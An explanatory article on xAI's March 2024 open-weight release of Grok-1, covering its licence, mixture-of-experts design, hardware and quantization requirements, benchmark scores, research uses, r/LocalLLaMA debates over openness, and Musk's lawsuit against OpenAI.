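# How r/LocalLLaMA received xAI's Grok-1 open-weight release

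## The release and the forum

Grok-1 is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Elon Musk's company xAI trained it in 2023 to power a chatbot named Grok, and on 17 March 2024 released it for anyone to download and use for free. It has 314 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which made it several times the size of the free models that hobbyists were then running at home. Many of those hobbyists met on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running language models on one's own machines instead of through a company's website. Few of them had a machine that could load Grok-1.

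A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model, while someone who uses it through a website can do only what the owner allows, and only for as long as the owner allows it. That difference explains much of the interest in the Grok-1 release.

### From chatbot to download

xAI introduced Grok on 3 November 2023. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) described a chatbot with a rebellious streak and live knowledge of X, the social network that Musk also owns. The company had spent four months developing Grok-1, after a 33-billion-parameter prototype named Grok-0, and it called the chatbot "a very early beta product". Musk posted "Just released Grok" on 5 November, as VentureBeat (2023) reported, though at that point only a limited number of people in the United States could try it, and others had to join a waiting list. Until the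 following March the only way in was X Premium+, a subscription that cost $16 a month. Subscribers typed questions into X and xAI's computers answered them. Nobody outside the company had the weights.

Early on Monday 11 March 2024, Musk wrote on X, "This week, @xAI will open source Grok." SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI to open-source its Grok language model* (2024) quoted the post that day and said that open-source releases often include the training dataset along with the code. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1, the largest open source mixture-of-experts model* (2024) pointed out that Musk had not specified which components he would open, or to what extent. He had sued OpenAI less than two weeks before, partly over its closed models, and The Decoder suspected that the lawsuit and the release were connected.

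xAI delivered on Sunday 17 March, just inside the promised week. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) is a very short note, a few paragraphs and three bullet points, which sent readers to GitHub, the site where programmers publish code. The weights were too bulky for an ordinary GitHub page, so xAI distributed them by torrent, a method in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, put the torrent at about 318 gigabytes. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, soon offered a direct download as well.

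### What xAI published and what it kept

The main item in the release was the weights of a base model, meaning a model that has learned to continue text but has had no further training in following instructions or holding a conversation. It was a snapshot from October 2023, when the main phase of training ended. The subtitle of Synthedia's *X.ai's Grok-1 Model is Officially Open-Source and Larger Than Expected* warns that the Grok assistant ran on a different model. A base model may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. In *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024) at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, wrote that nobody should expect Grok-1 to do well as a chatbot without the missing stages of training. Anyone who wanted the advertised chatbot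 would have to do that training themselves or keep paying for X.

xAI released the weights along with the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and a small amount of code. In the README file, xAI described the code as an example for loading and running the model. The code loads the weights, runs the model on a test input and prints the output. xAI warned that part of the code was inefficient. Its engineers had chosen a simple implementation so that they could check the model's correctness without writing custom kernels, the specialised routines that make a model run fast on a particular chip.

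xAI released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence that lets anyone use the material commercially, modify it and pass it on without asking or paying xAI. Users must reproduce the licence and the copyright notice and state what they have changed, and they get no warranty or trademark rights, as VentureBeat summarised the terms on the day of the release. The README limits the licence to the files in the repository and the weights of Grok-1, so the licence gave no rights over the chatbot or later models.

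xAI kept back the training data, and the release note says only that there was "a large amount of text data". It kept back the training code too: the note mentions a custom system built on JAX and Rust (a numerical computing library and a programming language), but the repository contains nothing for training a model. Asif and colleagues noted that the company had not disclosed the hardware either. And the download had no connection to live posts on X, which Musk had advertised as Grok's great advantage over its rivals. VentureBeat thought the missing data did not much matter for using the model, since xAI had already trained it. That is fair as far as it goes. But without the data an outsider cannot find out what the model learned from, and VentureBeat itself could only presume that the answer was posts on X.

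Whether Grok-1 is "open source" depends on the definition. It is an open-weight model because people can download its weights, whatever else xAI withholds. It is also open source in the strict sense, because the Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, change and share it. But some people argue that source in software is the material from which a programmer can rebuild the program, so an open-source model should come with the data and code needed to train it again. Grok-1 does not meet that standard. Musk used the phrase "open source", and most of the press followed him. xAI used the more modest "open-weights model" in its README, and did not use Musk's phrase there or in the release note.

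### Eight experts, two at a time

Grok-1 uses only some of its 314 billion weights to process each token, or piece of text. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's parallel sub-networks.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers, 64 in Grok-1. In a conventional, or dense, model, every token uses every weight in every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one part of the layer, the feed-forward network, with several parallel networks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to those with the highest scores, and combines their outputs, giving higher-scoring experts more influence. Grok-1 has eight experts, and the router uses two for each token. The name "experts" is a little misleading,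 since nobody assigns them subjects such as law or cooking, and any specialization emerges in training.

xAI gives the share of weights active on any one token as 25%, which Asif and colleagues convert to about 79 billion parameters. So Grok-1 does roughly the arithmetic of a dense model a quarter of its size. It does not get by with a quarter of the memory. The next token may go to a different pair of experts, and all eight have to be at hand. For people at home this is the wrong way round, because what they usually run short of is VRAM, the memory on a graphics card, which limits the size of model that will run fast.

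Two other open-weight models were the natural comparison that March. Llama 2 70B, from Meta, is a dense model with 70 billion parameters. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, is a mixture of experts like Grok-1, with 47 billion. Asif and colleagues worked out that Grok-1 was about four and a half times as big as Meta's model and nearly seven times as big as Mistral's. (VentureBeat listed Mixtral at 12 billion, which is close to the number of parameters it uses per token, next to the full 314 billion for Grok-1. That makes the gap look about four times wider than it was.)

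xAI released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, the same licence as Mixtral. Its terms were freer than those of Meta's Llama 2, a far smaller model. Meta's licence requires the very largest companies to ask for permission and forbids using the model to improve competing ones. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, had said in 2023 that Meta's licence did not meet that definition.

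### The people on r/LocalLLaMA

The forum is named after Meta's LLaMA models. Meta released the first one to researchers in February 2023, case by case and for non-commercial use, and the weights soon leaked. Meta's own code for running the model was written for fairly expensive Nvidia hardware. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov got LLaMA working on ordinary processors, and his free program, llama.cpp, became the standard way to run models at home. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of llama.cpp, notes that popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio are built on it.

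r/LocalLLaMA dates from the same month. Its stated purpose was to discuss Meta's model, but Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, found members posting about technology policy, news, coding and the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic as well. By then the forum was in the top 5% of Reddit by size. On 28 April 2025 it was in the top 1%, according to Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, who made the most detailed study of it. They gathered posts and comments from March 2023 to January 2025, a span with the Grok-1 release near its middle, and after removing bots, deleted items and trivial replies they had 731,615 comments by 61,408 people.

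Lee and colleagues describe the forum's members as a mix of casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry. Reddit as a whole leans young and male, but almost nobody on this forum labels their account with a role or background, so the researchers had no systematic demographic data. They found that a small core of users writes much of the discussion. In the threads they sampled, the typical participant had left a single comment, which makes it risky to generalize about what the forum thinks.

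Their machines are better documented. *SpecExec* (2024), a paper on speeding up models on consumer hardware, surveyed the hardware used in communities such as this one. A popular set-up was a desktop or rented machine with one consumer graphics card holding 12 to 24 gigabytes of VRAM, and 32 to 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Another was a MacBook with 16 gigabytes of memory in total. The paper notes that its survey may not be representative, and some enthusiasts certainly had more. Hegghammer (2026), in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, recalls spending £1,500 in 2024 on two used cards with 48 gigabytes between them. The Grok-1 download was more than six times that size.

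Hegghammer, an academic, bought the cards partly to process jihadi propaganda without sending it to anyone. Privacy comes up often on the forum too. Lee and colleagues quote a member whose model helps patients talk through their problems in therapy, and others who did not want a company reading their code. Members also complained that OpenAI had broken their working set-ups by changing ChatGPT without notice, which cannot happen to a model stored on one's own disk. Some wanted models that would not refuse requests for horror stories or erotic role-play. Among the reasons for running models locally, the researchers tagged tinkering most often, 284 times, compared with 144 for cost and 129 for privacy. One member had a model that re-sorted the morning's news feed by interest. The researchers picked heavily commented threads, so these counts are a rough guide at best.

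Running models at home does not reliably save money. One member estimated that a job of eight billion tokens had cost $20 in electricity at home and would have cost $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another calculated that an Apple laptop would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices.

One reason for companies that make models to care what the forum's members think is that members test the models. In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher then at OpenAI, wrote that he trusted only two evaluations of language models: Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers, and the comments on r/LocalLLaMA. Published test scores are easy to inflate, and Lee and colleagues saw members challenge suspiciously good ones and report where a much-praised model had failed on tasks of their own.

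The other reason is that members work for free. When somebody posted a promising model named WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, other members donated the computing power and shared the results. Members also shrink models to fit home machines, fix the software and write guides. One member remarked that a series of useful projects had grown up around Llama without Meta having to build any of them. Model makers have since joined in. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* counts 47 model-making affiliations among the contributors to llama.cpp.

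That kind of help depends on people being able to run the model. Lee and colleagues found that many members judge a release by what it lets them do, and have little patience with arguments over definitions. These members wanted to know whether they could use Grok-1 with one or two graphics cards and a script that even its makers called inefficient. Other members hold that a model released without its training data and code is not open source, however generous the licence. They questioned whether Grok-1 was open, as Musk had invited them to do by calling it open source.

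## What it took to run Grok-1, and how well it performed

Grok-1 needed far more memory than one or two consumer graphics cards had. xAI published its 314 billion weights at 8 bits (one byte) each, so they take up about 314 gigabytes. A top consumer card had 24 gigabytes of VRAM, so holding the model takes 14 cards. At 4 bits per weight, the total falls to 157 gigabytes, or seven cards. These totals exclude the memory needed for calculations and for a record of the text so far. Based on the dimensions in xAI's README, that record takes about 2 gigabytes at Grok-1's maximum length of 8,192 tokens.

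The mixture-of-experts design does not lower these totals, since all eight experts have to be in memory, but it does reduce the arithmetic. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per token for every weight it uses, so Grok-1, with a quarter of its weights active, does about 158 billion operations per token, while a dense model of its size would do 628 billion. A program could leave the idle experts on disk and load them when the router picks them, but it would then spend most of its time waiting for the disk.

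### Fewer bits per weight

The usual way to fit a large model into less memory is quantization, or storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, 8 bits can represent 256, and 4 bits only 16. A program divides the weights into small blocks, calculates a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest step on that scale. In llama.cpp's standard 8-bit format, 32 weights share one 16-bit scale, so each weight takes up an average of 8.5 bits. The effect of the rounding errors is usually too small to notice at 8 bits, but at 2 or 3 bits the model's answers can get noticeably worse.

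Precision also explains why estimates of Grok-1's memory needs differ so much. Willison thought it would probably need 320 gigabytes of VRAM, which is the size of xAI's 8-bit download, rounded up. Another estimate, 124 gigabytes, works out to a little over 3 bits per weight. Both are reasonable at those precisions, but they leave almost no room for working memory.

At first llama.cpp could not load Grok-1 because it needs specific code for each model architecture. A volunteer, arki05 (2024), supplied that code in *Add grok-1 support*. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, corrected how the code handled token order and approved it on 22 March, five days after the release. Arki05 uploaded a 6-bit version of the model the same day (*Q6_K*). *Grok-1 GGUF Quantizations*, the guide to these files, lists four versions, of 112.4, 125.4, 186.0 and 259.8 gigabytes, and recommends the 125.4-gigabyte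 version, which is 3-bit. Later mradermacher offered 14 more in *grok-1-GGUF*, from 116.3 to 336.4 gigabytes.

| Nominal bits per weight | Weights by plain arithmetic | 24 GB cards for that amount | Volunteers' files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 314 GB | 14 | 336 GB |
| 4 | 157 GB | 7 | 171 to 192 GB |
| 3 | 118 GB | 5 | 125 to 164 GB |
| 2 | 79 GB | 4 | 112 to 116 GB |

The files are larger than calculated because they also store the scales and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. So the recommended 3-bit file needs six cards. The two second-hand cards Hegghammer bought would have held less than half of it.

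llama.cpp can also run a model from a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower than VRAM, and for that the mixture of experts is a real advantage. To produce a token, the processor has to read only the active quarter of the weights, about 32 gigabytes of the 3-bit file. A desktop of the time could read perhaps 80 gigabytes a second, so two or three tokens a second was the most it could hope for. A dense model of the same size would have managed less than one. But the owner would first have needed about 128 gigabytes of memory, at least twice what the common home set-ups had. (On a machine with that much memory and one 24-gigabyte card, Unsloth's *Grok 2* later reported 5 or more tokens a second for xAI's next open model.) mradermacher marked the main 4-bit versions "fast, recommended" and the 6-bit one "very good quality", though these look like general descriptions of the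 formats and not tests of Grok-1.

### Eight rented A100s

xAI's own script was set up for eight data-centre cards. Asif and colleagues told readers to expect to need eight Nvidia A100s with 80 gigabytes each, or the equivalent. In *hardware requirements*, a discussion on Hugging Face, somebody who tried the script on a Windows PC got only an error, because it found one device and expected eight.

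Another participant rented eight A100s for about $15 an hour. The cards were running at full load 15 minutes after the first question, but the answer took about 25 minutes and cost around $6. The user described the answer as "a little shitty". Four A100s would have halved the bill, but the user found that the weights did not fit on them.

In one of the thread's sample answers, Grok-1 responded to "Who are you?" with a statement that everyone who has ever lived has died. It then repeated a line about not knowing whether to be offended, complete with the point scores and reply counts of a Reddit page, which suggests that xAI's training text included Reddit threads. When the user asked about Elon Musk, it produced a numbered list of companies he had founded that included SpaceX and the Boring Company twice. The user had set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token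 is, almost to zero. Base models easily fall into loops at that setting, so the samples probably make Grok-1 look worse than it was. One reader thought they were a good start for a model that nobody yet knew how to prompt, but the person paying for the cards soon lost interest.

*Grok-1 Weights Released* describes how a University of Kentucky team got both good and bad text from Grok-1. When the team ran xAI's test prompt, a remark that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, Grok-1 continued fluently in the voice of somebody with 20 years in the games industry. The team then asked for a conversation between a therapist and a client who was confused about money. Grok-1 instead repeated an instruction that the conversation should be as long as possible and end with a goodbye. Claude 3, Mistral Medium and ChatGPT 3.5 all wrote the conversation. The team was not surprised that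 Grok-1 failed, since the model had not been trained for chat.

### Test scores

xAI had published scores for Grok-1 in November 2023, four months before it released the weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, HumanEval asks for short Python functions, GSM8k consists of school word problems, and MATH has harder mathematics problems. The figures below are the percentages that xAI gave.

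| Model | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8k | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 68.9 | 29.9 | 56.8 | 13.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 57.1 | 23.5 |
| Grok-1 | 73.0 | 63.2 | 62.9 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 67.0 | 92.0 | 42.5 |

xAI wrote that Grok-1 had surpassed every other model in its compute class, including GPT-3.5 and Inflection-1. That is slightly too strong, because the company's own figures have Inflection-1 level with Grok-1 on GSM8k. The Decoder put Grok-1 on a par with GPT-3.5 and added that many open models had reached that level by March.

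The questions in these tests are on the web, and xAI admitted that it could not rule out having accidentally trained on them. So its staff also hand-graded several models on a Hungarian school-leaving math exam published after xAI had collected its training data. Grok-1 got 59%, Claude 2 got 55% and GPT-4 got 68%. GPT-3.5, which had almost the same MATH score as Grok-1, got only 41%. The exam results are better evidence for Grok-1 than the table is, though they come from a single exam that xAI graded itself.

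It is also not certain which version of Grok-1 xAI tested. Weights & Biases' *xAI Launches Grok, a New LLM with Real-Time Knowledge*, written that November, describes a model that xAI had already fine-tuned on feedback from people and from the earlier Grok-0. If xAI tested that version, the scores are for weights it never released.

Asif and colleagues tested the downloadable weights. The model ran so slowly that they used only three MMLU subjects: high school mathematics, college mathematics and global facts. They put five worked examples before each question to show the base model the pattern to continue. Grok-1 scored 39.6%, 41% and 44%. Mixtral, with less than a sixth of the parameters, scored 38.5%, 46% and 51%, and Llama 2 70B scored 35.6%, 40% and 48%. Two older models of about 175 billion parameters, BLOOM and OPT, did much worse in mathematics, mostly scoring around the 25% expected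 from guessing. The team called Grok-1's results "underwhelming" for a model that needed so much hardware.

The results are underwhelming, but the test was too small to rank the three leading models. MMLU has 270 questions in high school mathematics and 100 in each of the other two subjects. Of these 470 questions, Mixtral got about 201 right, Grok-1 about 192 and Llama 2 about 184. On a 100-question test, chance can easily move a score by five points. The results also do not contradict xAI's 73%, because these subjects are hard for models in general. Mixtral did poorly on them too, yet it scores about 72% on the full exam.

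The team also gave the models prompts chosen to provoke them and measured how toxic their continuations were. Grok-1 averaged 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1, a little better than Mixtral's 0.378 but worse than GPT-4's 0.222. Asif and colleagues wondered whether xAI had intended the toxicity, given Grok's advertised "rebellious streak". As a caveat, they gave a simpler explanation, which is that the released model had not had the later training that usually reduces toxicity.

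Ten days after the Grok-1 release, the software company Databricks published DBRX, a mixture of experts with 132 billion parameters, about 40% of Grok-1's size. *Introducing DBRX* reported that the tuned version, DBRX Instruct, scored 73.7% on MMLU, 70.1% on HumanEval and 66.9% on GSM8k, ahead of Grok-1 on all three. Databricks took Grok-1's scores from xAI instead of running the model itself because, according to a footnote, the weights were not yet available in a format that its test software could use. According to another footnote, a newer version of the same software raised DBRX's GSM8k score to 72.8%. That gain of 5.9 points, with no change to the model, is larger than DBRX's original 4-point lead over Grok-1 on that test.

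The comparison also sets DBRX, a tuned model, against Grok-1, which may have been a base model. In Databricks' figures for Mixtral, tuning barely changed the MMLU score (71.9% for the base version and 71.4% for the tuned one) but raised the HumanEval score from 40.2% to 54.8%. A base model's MMLU score is therefore a fair guide to what it has learned, while its coding score may be well below what the same weights could achieve after more training. Neither score is much of a guide to whether the model can hold a conversation. Still, DBRX matched Grok-1's published scores with a much smaller open model, which made it hard to justify buying hardware for Grok-1.

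Open models have advanced since Grok-1's release. In September 2025, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) listed a tuned Qwen3 model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token at 81.6% on MMLU and 90.7% on MATH, and open models had improved further by late 2026.

### Uses other than running it at home

The complaint that Grok-1 was useless is close to the truth for a hobbyist with one or two cards. The obvious alternative was to rent hardware. AI News' *DBRX* (2024), an edition of a daily digest of AI forums, mentions an r/LocalLLaMA post about tools that set up open models on machines from the rental site Vast.ai within ten minutes. At $15 an hour, a curious member could afford an evening with Grok-1, but renting made less sense for someone who wanted a private model that was always available.

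HPC-AI Tech, which sells software for training and running big models, soon made Grok-1 easier to run on large servers by converting it from JAX to PyTorch, a much more widely used framework. The company announced the new version on 25 March and claimed that it responded nearly four times as fast on an eight-card server (*314 Billion Parameter Grok-1 Inference Accelerated by 3.8x*, 2024). The developers of vLLM, popular software for serving models to many users at once, did not add support for Grok-1 until February 2025 (vLLM, 2025).

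ModelScope, a Chinese platform for AI models, fine-tuned HPC-AI Tech's version of Grok-1, training it further for a particular task. It used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. ModelScope's *Hands-on Training and Inference with Grok 300B* reports that the training took about four hours on eight A100s and used about 10,000 Chinese examples. Each example gave a passage and an answer, and the model had to write the question. ModelScope showed two results. In one, Grok-1 reproduced the reference question exactly, and in the other it asked nearly the same thing in different words. This suggests that the raw model could learn to follow a task with fairly little computing.

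The run used 21 gigabytes on each card, and ModelScope suggested that consumer cards with 24 gigabytes would in theory be enough. But the software kept most of the model in ordinary memory, and the weights take up 628 gigabytes at the 16 bits per weight that ModelScope used. Hardly anyone has a home machine with eight cards and that much memory.

Access to the weights let researchers study Grok-1's internals, which a chatbot subscription would not have allowed. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the experts inside Grok-1, Mixtral and the smaller DeepSeekMoE. The researchers measured how alike the experts' weights were, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction and 0 means unrelated. Mixtral's experts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.4, while Grok-1's were close to zero. Because two experts could do the same job with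 their parts in a different order, the researchers also rearranged the parts for the best match, but Grok-1's scores stayed at around 0.01.

Lo and colleagues then fed the model a few words of text and switched on all eight experts in each layer, including the six that the router would have left idle. The experts gave very similar outputs, even though their weights were unrelated. The researchers guess that each expert is so large that it learns a bit of everything. If they are right, Grok-1 may have no distinct specialists to extract, though one user in the Hugging Face thread hoped that somebody would separate its experts.

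The most prominent commercial plan came from Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, promised on X to fine-tune Grok for conversational search and offer it to paying Pro users, according to BTW Media's *xAI open-sources base model of Grok without any training code*. Perplexity had the money and hardware for this, and the Apache licence allowed it. But the company does not seem to have released such a model, and may well have dropped the idea once smaller models could do the same work.

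## What people said about its size and Musk's openness

Nobody seems to have studied how r/LocalLLaMA reacted to Grok-1. This account draws on daily digests, general research about the forum and comments from other sites, rather than the forum's own threads. It has the least evidence for the first few days, when members probably had the most to say.

### The first two weeks

The daily digest AINews covered the release on 18 March 2024, the day after it happened. That edition drew on X and Discord, a chat service where many AI projects run servers, but not yet on Reddit. Language models wrote most of the summaries, so the summaries are more reliable on what people discussed than on how many held a given view.

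The editor of AINews welcomed a brand-new open model but thought its size would make it hard to fine-tune, and noted that Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, was already poking fun at this. The editor also passed on speculation that Grok-1 was an undertrained, "upcycled" version of Grok-0. Upcycling means copying part of a smaller trained model several times to make the experts, then training further. Lo and colleagues later found that the weights of Grok-1's experts do not resemble each other, which is evidence against upcycling because copies of one network probably still would. It is harder to say whether xAI undertrained the model, since the company never disclosed how much text it used.

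On X, a post with 21,000 views said Grok-1 was on a par with Mixtral "despite being 10x larger" (the true figure is nearer seven) and suggested that more training might improve it. Another post said that Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model leaked from Mistral, was better. People on several Discord servers discussed whether anyone could afford to run Grok-1 and how to transfer it. Someone suggested mailing hard drives, which would avoid the fees cloud companies charge for large downloads.

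The Discord discussions summarized in the 21 March edition of AINews were no more enthusiastic. On the server of Nous Research, a group that fine-tunes open models, members doubted that a small improvement over GPT-3.5 justified so large a model. On the server for LM Studio, a program for running models at home, some people were sticking to Gemma 2B or Mistral 7B, which have 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, because of their hardware. LM Studio's users are probably the closest match to r/LocalLLaMA's members in hardware, but they are still a different group.

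That edition was also the first to include r/LocalLLaMA, with post titles, short summaries and upvotes but no comments. Grok-1 is not on the list. The most popular entry, with 349 upvotes, was a meme about Microsoft destroying open-source AI. Cerebrum 8x7b, a new model based on Mixtral, was second with 201. Other members asked whether to buy a card with 24 gigabytes of VRAM, or whether old cryptocurrency-mining cards were worth buying at $20 each. The list covers only one day's posts, four days after the release, so it doesn't show that the forum had lost interest in Grok-1. Members may well have had their big discussion of it earlier in the week.

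Grok-1 does turn up a week later. AINews' *Jamba* (2024), the edition of 28 March, lists a forum post headed "Databricks reveals DBRX, the best open source language model", followed by the words "surpasses grok-1, mixtral, and other open weight models". AINews often added its own gloss after a title, so the comparison may not be the poster's. Another member had DBRX running on a MacBook with 96 gigabytes of memory, where it took up about 66 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and produced about six tokens a second. Grok-1 would not have fitted on that machine at the same precision. Eleven days after xAI's release, then, members had a model with better published scores that one of them could run on a laptop. (A third post complained that DBRX did badly in a practical test of answering questions from documents, so the forum did not simply take Databricks' word for it.)

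The comments under Slashdot's *Grok AI Goes Open Source* (2024) offer a useful comparison because Slashdot is an older technology site with a broader readership. One reader wrote that Musk was giving everyone the keys to the Matrix, and another replied that it was more like "a couple of wooden blocks to play with". One commenter thought Grok-1 was too big for home use and expected an ordinary processor to need several seconds per token. Another noted that the model uses only two experts per token and hoped for a few tokens a second. The second estimate is closer for anyone with enough memory. A third commenter priced a suitable Amazon server at $98.32 an hour (about $860,000 a year), more than six times the hourly rate that the tester on Hugging Face paid.

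People in several places complained about Grok-1's size within days of the release, with good reason. Members of r/LocalLLaMA probably felt the same way, but the digests do not record what they said.

### Purists and pragmatists

The study by Lee and colleagues is much better evidence of what the forum's members think about openness. But neither the paper nor its appendices mention Grok, xAI or Musk, so applying its findings to Grok-1 is an inference. One member quoted in the study wanted better multilingual models and knew of only one open-weight model that was good at Finnish, with "over 300B params". That might be Grok-1, but Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B also fits.

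The researchers had collected 52,518 posts, too many to read along with their comments. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped similar posts with a clustering program. This gave them 56 topics, of which they judged 23 relevant. From the relevant topics and the many posts that fitted no topic, they picked heavily commented threads, 55 on openness and the reasons for using open models and 79 on how members build things together. The first author then read the discussions and labelled the ideas in them.

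The study is good evidence of which arguments members make, but much weaker evidence of how common each one is. Only one person did the labelling, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have chosen the same labels, although the team met regularly to discuss them. The paper gives the sample size as both 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments. The researchers also left out posts about specific consumer hardware, where complaints about a model's size are likely to appear.

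Lee and colleagues found that the members they call "open source purists", who want to protect the term, disagree about what it requires. Some insist on the training data and code, so that others can rebuild the model. One of them, a researcher, complained that "not a single paper since transformers" could be replicated. (The transformer is the 2017 design behind nearly all language models.) Other purists go by the text of traditional software licences, which have never required a program's author to open every asset, such as icons, provided users can substitute their own. These purists see weights as similar to icons, so they consider the code for running the model enough.

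Grok-1 fails the first test but easily passes the second. The Slashdot commenter who called it "by far the largest true-open-source" model also judged it by its licence, and named Apache and MIT as the kind that count.

The pragmatists cared less about the term "open source". One called the source of a language model "economically useless", since hardly anyone can afford to retrain one, and thought the weights were far more valuable. Another was happy to let Meta call its models open source because releasing them was in the "spirit" of open source. Pragmatists also weren't bothered by Meta's licence restrictions, because the commercial limits are far above what an individual or a typical business is likely to earn from the model.

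The pragmatic defence of Llama depends on people being able to use the model, even if it sounds friendly to any company that gives away weights and keeps its data. Grok-1 had a better licence than Llama 2 but was far less suited to members' machines. A pragmatist who forgave Meta's licence because it made no difference to home use would, by the same reasoning, give xAI little credit for a generous one.

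The members Lee and colleagues sampled knew that companies release models for selfish reasons. A company can give away one product to raise demand for another that it sells. One member described open-weight models as the competitors' response to OpenAI's attempt to monopolize the technology. Members did not hold these motives against the companies. They asked for an arrangement that benefits both sides and did not expect pure intentions.

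If that attitude carried over to Grok-1, few members would have minded that Musk wanted to embarrass a rival. They would have cared about what they got from the release. In the first weeks, that was a very large file that volunteers had to convert and compress before even a well-equipped hobbyist could load it.

### The lawsuit and the emails

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left in 2018. On 29 February 2024, eleven days before he announced the Grok release, he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Quartz reported that he alleged breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices, and asked the court to make OpenAI open its research and technology to the public. In his complaint, he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its main investor.

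The complaint cited OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk calls OpenAI 'a lie'* quotes its promise that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology" to benefit the public, though only "when applicable". The phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" give OpenAI a lot of discretion over whether to open source its technology.

OpenAI answered on 5 March, six days before Musk's post about Grok, with a blog post containing emails from its early years (OpenAI, 2024). In one, Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, discussed an article on the dangers of open AI. According to the article, a safe AI might be harder to build than an unsafe one, and publishing everything would then help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone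 should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup."

OpenAI's main text ends the quotation there. VentureBeat printed the rest of the sentence, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". The omitted words do little to help Musk, since Sutskever was describing openness as a way to attract staff.

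Fortune (2024) took the emails to mean that Musk had approved keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, closed. A one-word reply to a long email is weak evidence of a considered policy, but it is still awkward for Musk because his complaint alleged that OpenAI was already refining an AGI for Microsoft's profit. If that was true, the time at which he had agreed to less openness had arrived. OpenAI also said that in 2017 he had wanted to own a majority of a for-profit version of the company and be its chief executive, which weakens his complaint about profit more than his complaint about openness.

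Musk restarted the case in federal court in August 2024, and it went to trial in April 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. By then Musk was seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

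As of late 2026 the verdict appears to stand, but it does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to be open. The Decoder noted that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, so they did not rule on the allegations.

### Consistency or gesture

In early March 2024, Musk was asking a court to make OpenAI open its technology while his own company sold access to a closed chatbot. The simplest argument for the release is that it ended this contradiction. xAI gave away a model that had been expensive to train and let competitors use it. The Apache licence is also irrevocable, so people who downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever Musk decides later. OpenAI had not released the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

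One reply is that Musk had asked OpenAI to be more open than xAI was with Grok-1. He wanted OpenAI to make its research and technology public, but xAI published no training data, training code or paper describing how it had built the model. If OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 in the same way, Musk could still have complained that it was keeping its research secret.

A better defence of Musk makes the release less important. His lawsuit was about promises OpenAI had allegedly made while raising money as a charity, including $38 million from him. xAI had taken no donations, so it could have kept Grok-1 closed without contradicting his legal case. The release helped him in public, because "OpenAI is a lie" sounds better from someone whose own model people can download.

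The opposing view is that the release was a gesture. The weights were five months old and, on most accounts, about as good as GPT-3.5, which was no longer a leading model. xAI therefore gave up little of commercial value, and it kept the tuned version that subscribers were paying for. Musk also announced the release less than a week after OpenAI published emails that made him look like a hypocrite. PC Gamer wrote that his quarrel with OpenAI had apparently spurred the move, and The Decoder suggested a possible link with the lawsuit. The timing is circumstantial evidence, but it is hard to believe it was a coincidence.

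Someone defending xAI can accept all this and still say it matters very little. The motive does not change what the licence allows. Many people who do their own fine-tuning also want a base model, because nobody has yet trained it to refuse requests or talk in a particular style. Meta and Mistral withheld their data too, so if that makes a release a gesture, nearly every well-known open model of the time was one, although Meta and Mistral were not suing anyone for being closed. This defence mostly works, but it depends on people being able to use the weights.

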